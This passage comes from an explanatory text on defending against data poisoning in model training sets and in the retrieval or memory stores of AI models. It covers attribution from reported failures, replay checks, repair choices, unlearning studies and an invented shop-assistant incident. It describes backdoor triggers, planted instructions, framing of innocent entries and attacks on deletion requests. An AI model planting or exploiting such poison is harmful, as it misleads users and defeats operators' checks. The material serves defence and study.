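The assumption can fail when many training examples are poisoned. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding one more changed nothing, and the trigger's measured strength fell to about zero. The researchers had to use random 30% samples instead. Lin and colleagues had the same problem when they used only half-size subsets to estimate average marginal effects.

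### Rare but legitimate examples

Methods that look for unusual examples can also mistake rare groups for poison. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this with pictures of birds, in which most water birds appear over water and only a few on land. A model tends to misclassify those few. One remedy, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them more often when training a second.

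Poisoned examples, like rare legitimate ones, are hard to learn because they are few and contradict the general pattern. In the bird tests, Just Train Twice selected 98–100% of the poisoned pictures for repetition, along with about 95% of the rarest legitimate group. In one case, repeating the selected pictures raised the attack's success rate from zero to over 97%.

Poison defences make the opposite mistake. EPIc, for example, removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, including many pictures from rare groups. In one test, the lowest accuracy for any group was 41% when the defence removed such pictures and 55% when they stayed in. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule based only on an example's loss can separate poison from a legitimate minority.

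An outlier score alone is a bad reason for an operator to delete training examples, because they may be the model's only examples of an unusual dialect or a rare disease.

### What a known failure adds

A search can work without an observed failure. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks the training examples of a text summariser by their influence on 1,000 clean documents. A reviewer would have to inspect the top 20% of the ranking to cover 87–89% of the poison, or the top 10% to cover 71–73%.

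A recorded failure shows which part of the output was wrong, and using this information can greatly improve the ranking. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 science questions, 500 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples paired a trigger with wrong answers in some contexts, while clean examples contained the same trigger in other contexts and had correct answers. Each response consisted of an answer and an explanation. The table shows the share of the poisoned examples that ranked in the top 500 when the score measured the whole response, and when it measured only how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer.

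| Method | Whole response | Wrong answer only |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 11% | 20% |
| LESS | 11% | 21% |
| Gradient similarity | 12% | 22% |
| TracIn | 50% | 84% |

A random ranking would find 10% of the poisoned examples. Averaging the score over the whole response dilutes the wrong answer among the many tokens of the explanation. When the attacker had corrupted the explanations instead, scoring the explanation worked better for gradient similarity, so the investigator should score the part of the response that went wrong. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest when scoring the wrong answer cut the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

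When TracIn scored only the wrong answer, it flagged 0.1% of the clean examples that contained the trigger. Representation similarity flagged 21% of them, twice as many as random selection, because it responds to the trigger whether or not the answer is wrong.

Starting from a known failure also avoids part of the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. If a user reports that the model mistakes a dog in a hat for a cat, the investigator can look for the training pictures that led the model to associate hats with cats, without first deciding whether hats are suspicious. A rare picture of a water bird on land has little to do with that mistake, so it should score low. But the search would find the same hat pictures whether an attacker edited the hats in or the cats were really wearing them.

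## Checking the suspects and cleaning the store

A search produces a list of suspect entries, which may include clean entries and miss poisoned ones. Before permanently changing the store, the investigator can check the list by running replays on a frozen copy.

### Five checks in order

1. Remove all the suspects and replay.
2. Supply only the suspects and replay.
3. Put the suspects back into the cleaned store one at a time, replaying after each.
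4. Leave the suspects in, remove an equal number of random entries instead, and replay.
5. Repeat the first check with reworded and unrelated inputs.

If the failure stops in the first check, the remaining entries do not cause it for this input. Some suspects may still be harmless, because removing one harmful entry along with ten harmless ones also stops the failure. The replays also need repeating, because even if 20 replays all run without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 replays without a failure.

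If the failure appears in the second check, the suspects are enough to cause it. If it doesn't, even though removing the suspects stopped it, they probably depend on something else in the store, such as a genuine fact that a planted instruction uses.

The third check finds which suspects cause the failure. Suppose the suspects in the eight-entry store are 3, 5 and 6, and either 3 or 6 is enough to cause the failure. Restoring 3 or 6 brings the failure back, but restoring 5 does not, so 5 can stay in the store.

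If poisoned entries cause the failure only in combination, restoring one suspect at a time won't reproduce it. The investigator then restores all the suspects except one, leaving out each in turn. Suppose the suspects are entries 3, 5 and 6, and the failure requires both 3 and 6. It will return when only 5 is left out, but not when 3 or 6 is missing.

Mixed patterns need one more round of replays. Suppose the suspects are entries 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the failure needs entry 3 together with either 6 or 7. Restoring each entry alone doesn't bring the failure back, and leaving out one entry at a time identifies only entry 3. If the investigator then keeps 3 in place and restores the others one at a time, 6 and 7 each bring the failure back. The three rounds take 11 replays in total.

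The fourth check, removing random entries, shows whether removing any entries would have stopped the failure, perhaps by shortening the prompt. When Tan and colleagues deleted random memories instead of MemAudit's suspects, the attacks worked about as often as before. In a large database, the random entries should come from the logged prompt, because five texts picked from millions would almost certainly not have been in that prompt.

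Reworded inputs can reveal poisoned entries that the retriever ranks too low to return for the original question. If 5% of possible wordings still cause the failure, there is a 36% chance that 20 rewordings will all miss it. Unrelated inputs mainly show whether the deletion has damaged other answers. They are unlikely to expose a dormant entry, because it takes effect only with its own trigger or subject. A store that passes all five checks may therefore still contain poison meant for other questions.

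### How many innocent entries a search accuses

Suppose a method finds every poisoned entry and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The table compares its results on 50 candidates and on a database of 8.8 million texts, the size of MS-MARCO.

| | 50 candidates | 8.8 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts | 5 | 5 |
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 0.45 on average | About 88,000 |
| Chance that a flagged text is poisoned | 92% | 0.006% |
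| Time to replay each flagged text once | About 4 seconds | About 16 hours |

Narrowing the candidates first therefore saves time and makes each accusation far more likely to be right. Still, at 0.45 wrong accusations per complaint, 1,000 complaints would lead to about 450 wrong accusations, which is a good reason to run the third check before deleting anything.

The threshold for acting should depend on the cost of each kind of error. Let a be the cost of deleting a clean entry and b the cost of leaving a poisoned one. Deletion has the lower expected cost when the probability that the entry is poisoned exceeds

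a / (a + b).

If a wrong deletion costs $10 and a missed poisoned entry costs $990, an entry should be deleted when the probability that it is poisoned exceeds 1%. That probability is well above 1% for a flagged text from the 50 candidates, but far below it for one from the whole database. If the entry might be the only correct source for a drug dose, deleting it wrongly could do as much harm as missing a poisoned entry, which raises the threshold to 50%. Setting an entry aside for review does less harm than deleting it if the entry turns out to be clean, so the threshold for review can be lower.

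### Framed entries and false reports

The five checks test what caused an answer, not whether it was wrong, so they cannot expose a false report about a correct answer. A correct answer also disappears when the investigator removes the genuine texts behind it and returns when the investigator restores them.

The main tracing studies do not cover false reports from users. Like Zhang and colleagues, Cui and Liu assume honest users, and they explicitly exclude deliberately false feedback. Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on failures they collected by running the attacked agent on test tasks, so nobody could file a false report.

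An attacker could also frame an innocent entry by making the harm depend on it. For example, a planted instruction might work only when a certain genuine document is in the prompt. Removing that document would stop the failure, but an operator who deleted it would lose good information and leave the instruction in place. The "false flag" that Shan and colleagues describe is a similar problem for training data.

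Researchers have tested related attacks on the removal of training data. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues add a set of examples that has little effect at first, because some of them hide the effect of the others. The attacker then requests the removal of the examples doing the hiding, and the harm appears once they are gone. *Hard to Forget* (2021) examines poisoned data designed to make later deletion requests slow and computationally demanding. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), the attacker corrupts part of the list of examples that a language model is supposed to forget. The model then appears to have forgotten them but keeps a hidden behaviour that a trigger can activate.

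A person should confirm that the reported answer is wrong before tracing begins. Making deletions reversible limits the damage if a false report gets through.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | The attacker wrote all of it | The operator loses it as evidence |
| Quarantine it | The evidence is incomplete, or good and bad content are mixed | Somebody has to review it |
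| Edit out the harmful span | Someone inserted a short passage into a useful document | The remaining text may still mislead the model |
| Roll back to a clean copy | The poison is widespread, and its arrival date is known | Later genuine entries disappear too |
| Rebuild from trusted sources | No clean copy exists, or nobody knows where entries came from | It is slow and discards other useful material |

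Quarantine keeps an entry out of retrieval without destroying it. Deletion can be reversible too. By default, Munirathinam's recovery tool for agent memory only hides the entries it deletes, so the operator can restore them. The tool also has a preview mode that lists every action before it is taken.

A preview is useful because a clean-up command can delete more than the operator intended. Munirathinam found that the connectors for three memory systems, mem0, Letta and Cognee, applied an expiry rule with no conditions to every entry, so an operator who forgot to fill in the condition could delete the whole memory. When a system keeps memories in several stores, a deletion can also succeed in one and fail in another, so the operator should check each store for the entry afterwards.

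Editing works only if the investigator has found the whole harmful span. Cui and Liu warn that a leftover fragment may become effective again if the operator divides the documents differently or rebuilds the index, or if a user asks a slightly different question. An edited document therefore needs the same checks as a suspect that the investigator has put back.

Rolling back to an earlier copy of the memory is a good option when poison has spread to entries that the agent wrote itself. The copy must predate the first poisoned entry, which may be much older than the first failure. The longer the poison went unnoticed, the more entries are lost. If a memory gains 40 entries a day and the first poisoned one arrived 30 days ago, rolling back discards about 1,200 entries. The operator can then re-enter the ones that came from trusted sources.

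### Why finding the examples does not repair a model

Deleting examples from the training file does not change a model that has already been trained on them. The developer has to retrain the model without them or try *machine unlearning*, which adjusts the existing model to remove their influence with less computation than retraining.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave each of eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training compute. They tested two models: an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2 on film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the images. For the reviews, the main attack used the word "Disney" as a trigger.

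One test used poison meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data, whereas the original training used 100 passes.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the other images | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
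| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its original answers on the poisoned images and stay close to them on the rest. Gradient ascent reverses the training steps for the poisoned images, and here it left the classifier guessing among ten classes. Retraining for the same number of passes did better than every unlearning method.

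Against this attack, continued training worked almost as well as retraining, but it usually failed against poison aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent weakened that kind of poison but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. No method removed every type of poison.

The researchers also used random noise as a harmless tracer. They added it to some training examples, recorded it, and later compared it with the gradient of the model's loss on the original examples. If unlearning had worked, the recorded noise would match the gradient no better than new noise would. Most methods passed the usual test, which uses the loss to guess whether an example was in the training set, but the tracer was still detectable. A model can therefore pass a standard unlearning test and still keep traces of the poison.

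Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse it. Experiments on simple regression models supported both explanations, but these results are weaker evidence about large networks.

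### When some of the poison is still missing

A developer rarely has a complete list of the poisoned entries. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a trigger and a wrong label on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poison had been identified. Removing 400 of the 500 images would still leave 100, many more than the 5 to 25 that were enough in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

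The number of poisoned examples left behind also matters, so the 80% figure is not a general rule. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' test on science questions, the attack almost stopped working even though about 80 poisoned examples remained.

Selective Synaptic Dampening disabled the trigger when only 50 of the 500 poisoned images had been identified. It finds the weights that matter much more to the identified poison than to the other data, and shrinks them. However, it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes.

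It also failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. A trigger depends heavily on a few weights, and some of these were 800 times as important to the poison as to the rest of the data. With the swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200, so there was no small group of weights to shrink.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain when undiscovered poison is most dangerous. If all the poisoned examples share a pattern, the model can relearn it from the few that remain and apply it to new inputs. If the errors are random wrong labels, the damage stays with the mislabelled examples. Their method, REM, tries to handle both cases:

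1. Add new, untrained neurons to the model.
2. Unlearn the identified poison without using the remaining data, which may contain more.
3. Train on the remaining data to restore accuracy, while steering any undiscovered poison into the new neurons.
4. Switch those neurons off.

REM was the only method in the comparison that did well at every level of discovery from 10% to 100% and on every kind of error. The tests used small image classifiers, so they do not show whether REM works on a large language model.

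### Newer results and the case for retraining

Some recent results on language models are better. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a way to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the developer then uses for unlearning. Across five poisoned models, this reduced attack success rates to between 0% and 5.1%. Performance fell by 0.3% on a general knowledge test and by 10.4% on a test of needless refusals. The method doesn't require a list of poisoned examples. An investigator with a recorded failure may already have the trigger in the saved input.

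*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* combines tracing with unlearning by gradient ascent to repair text summarisers trained on data that is 10% poisoned. Tracing took 14 minutes and unlearning another 14, compared with several hours for each retraining run. The poison had changed how much the models copied from their sources, and the repair reversed 92–96% of that change with almost no loss of summary quality. So gradient ascent can work, even though it ruined Pawelczyk and colleagues' image classifier.

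*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on an image classifier and found that, even when all the poison had been identified, their success varied considerably with the type and amount of poison. One method maintained accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

Retraining is the safer choice if the developer can afford it and has found nearly all the poison. For a fine-tuned model, the developer can go back to the version before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage, which might cost $100. For the 13-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, retraining costs about $28,000, and an unlearning attempt with a tenth of the compute costs $2,800. Trying unlearning first saves money on average if it has more than a 10% chance of success and the developer can tell whether it worked.

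The tracer experiment shows that this is the difficult part. In some image classifiers, further training on clean data alone has also brought back examples that unlearning seemed to have erased. The developer should therefore retest an unlearned model on the recorded failures after every later update. If much of the poison is probably still unidentified, retraining on the same data would reintroduce it, so the developer needs data from trusted sources or a method such as REM.

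### A worked incident

The following incident and its figures are invented. A shop's help assistant has a database of 200,000 texts, including posts by outside sellers, and retrieves ten for each question. A customer asks how long they have to return headphones, and the assistant replies "7 days". An employee confirms that the official limit is 30 days.

| Step | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the logged prompt | 20 | 18 fail |
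| Replay with ten unrelated clean texts | 10 | None fails |
| Test the ranking in blocks of ten | 4 | Blocks 1 and 2 fail, 3 and 4 do not, leaving 40 candidates |
| Score each candidate alone | 40 | The texts ranked 1, 2, 4, 6 and 13 stand out |
| Remove all five from the store | 20 | None fails |
| Supply only those five | 10 | 9 fail |
| Restore each one, four runs apiece | 20 | All except text 6 bring the failure back |
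| Remove four other texts from the prompt at random | 10 | 9 fail |
| Ask 20 reworded questions | 20 | 2 fail, both about "earbuds" |
| Score the ten texts in each failing prompt | 20 | The same new post ranks first in both |
| Remove that post and repeat both questions | 8 | None fails |
| Ask 30 unrelated questions before and after the deletions | 60 | 28 correct answers both times |
| Test the repaired service with the original question and 20 new rewordings | 40 | None fails |

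Text 6 is a genuine page about returning opened software within 7 days. It scored highly because it contains the wrong answer, but it does not mislead the assistant when the official policy is also in the prompt, so the operator puts it back. The random control removes four texts rather than five because only four of the suspects were in the original prompt.

The other four suspects and the earbuds post came from two seller accounts opened on the same day. The operator deletes the five posts, keeping copies as evidence, and quarantines the accounts' 31 other posts. A reviewer finds false claims about other products in three of them and restores the remaining 28. No customer had complained about those three, and the replays had not revealed them.

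The investigation takes 282 runs, or less than ten minutes at two seconds each, excluding reading time. Two-thirds of the runs check the suspects or the repair, and only 64 search for poisoned texts. Although none of the last 20 rewordings failed, up to 14% of possible wordings could still produce the wrong answer. The operator therefore saves the failing questions and asks them again, with new rewordings, whenever the database changes.
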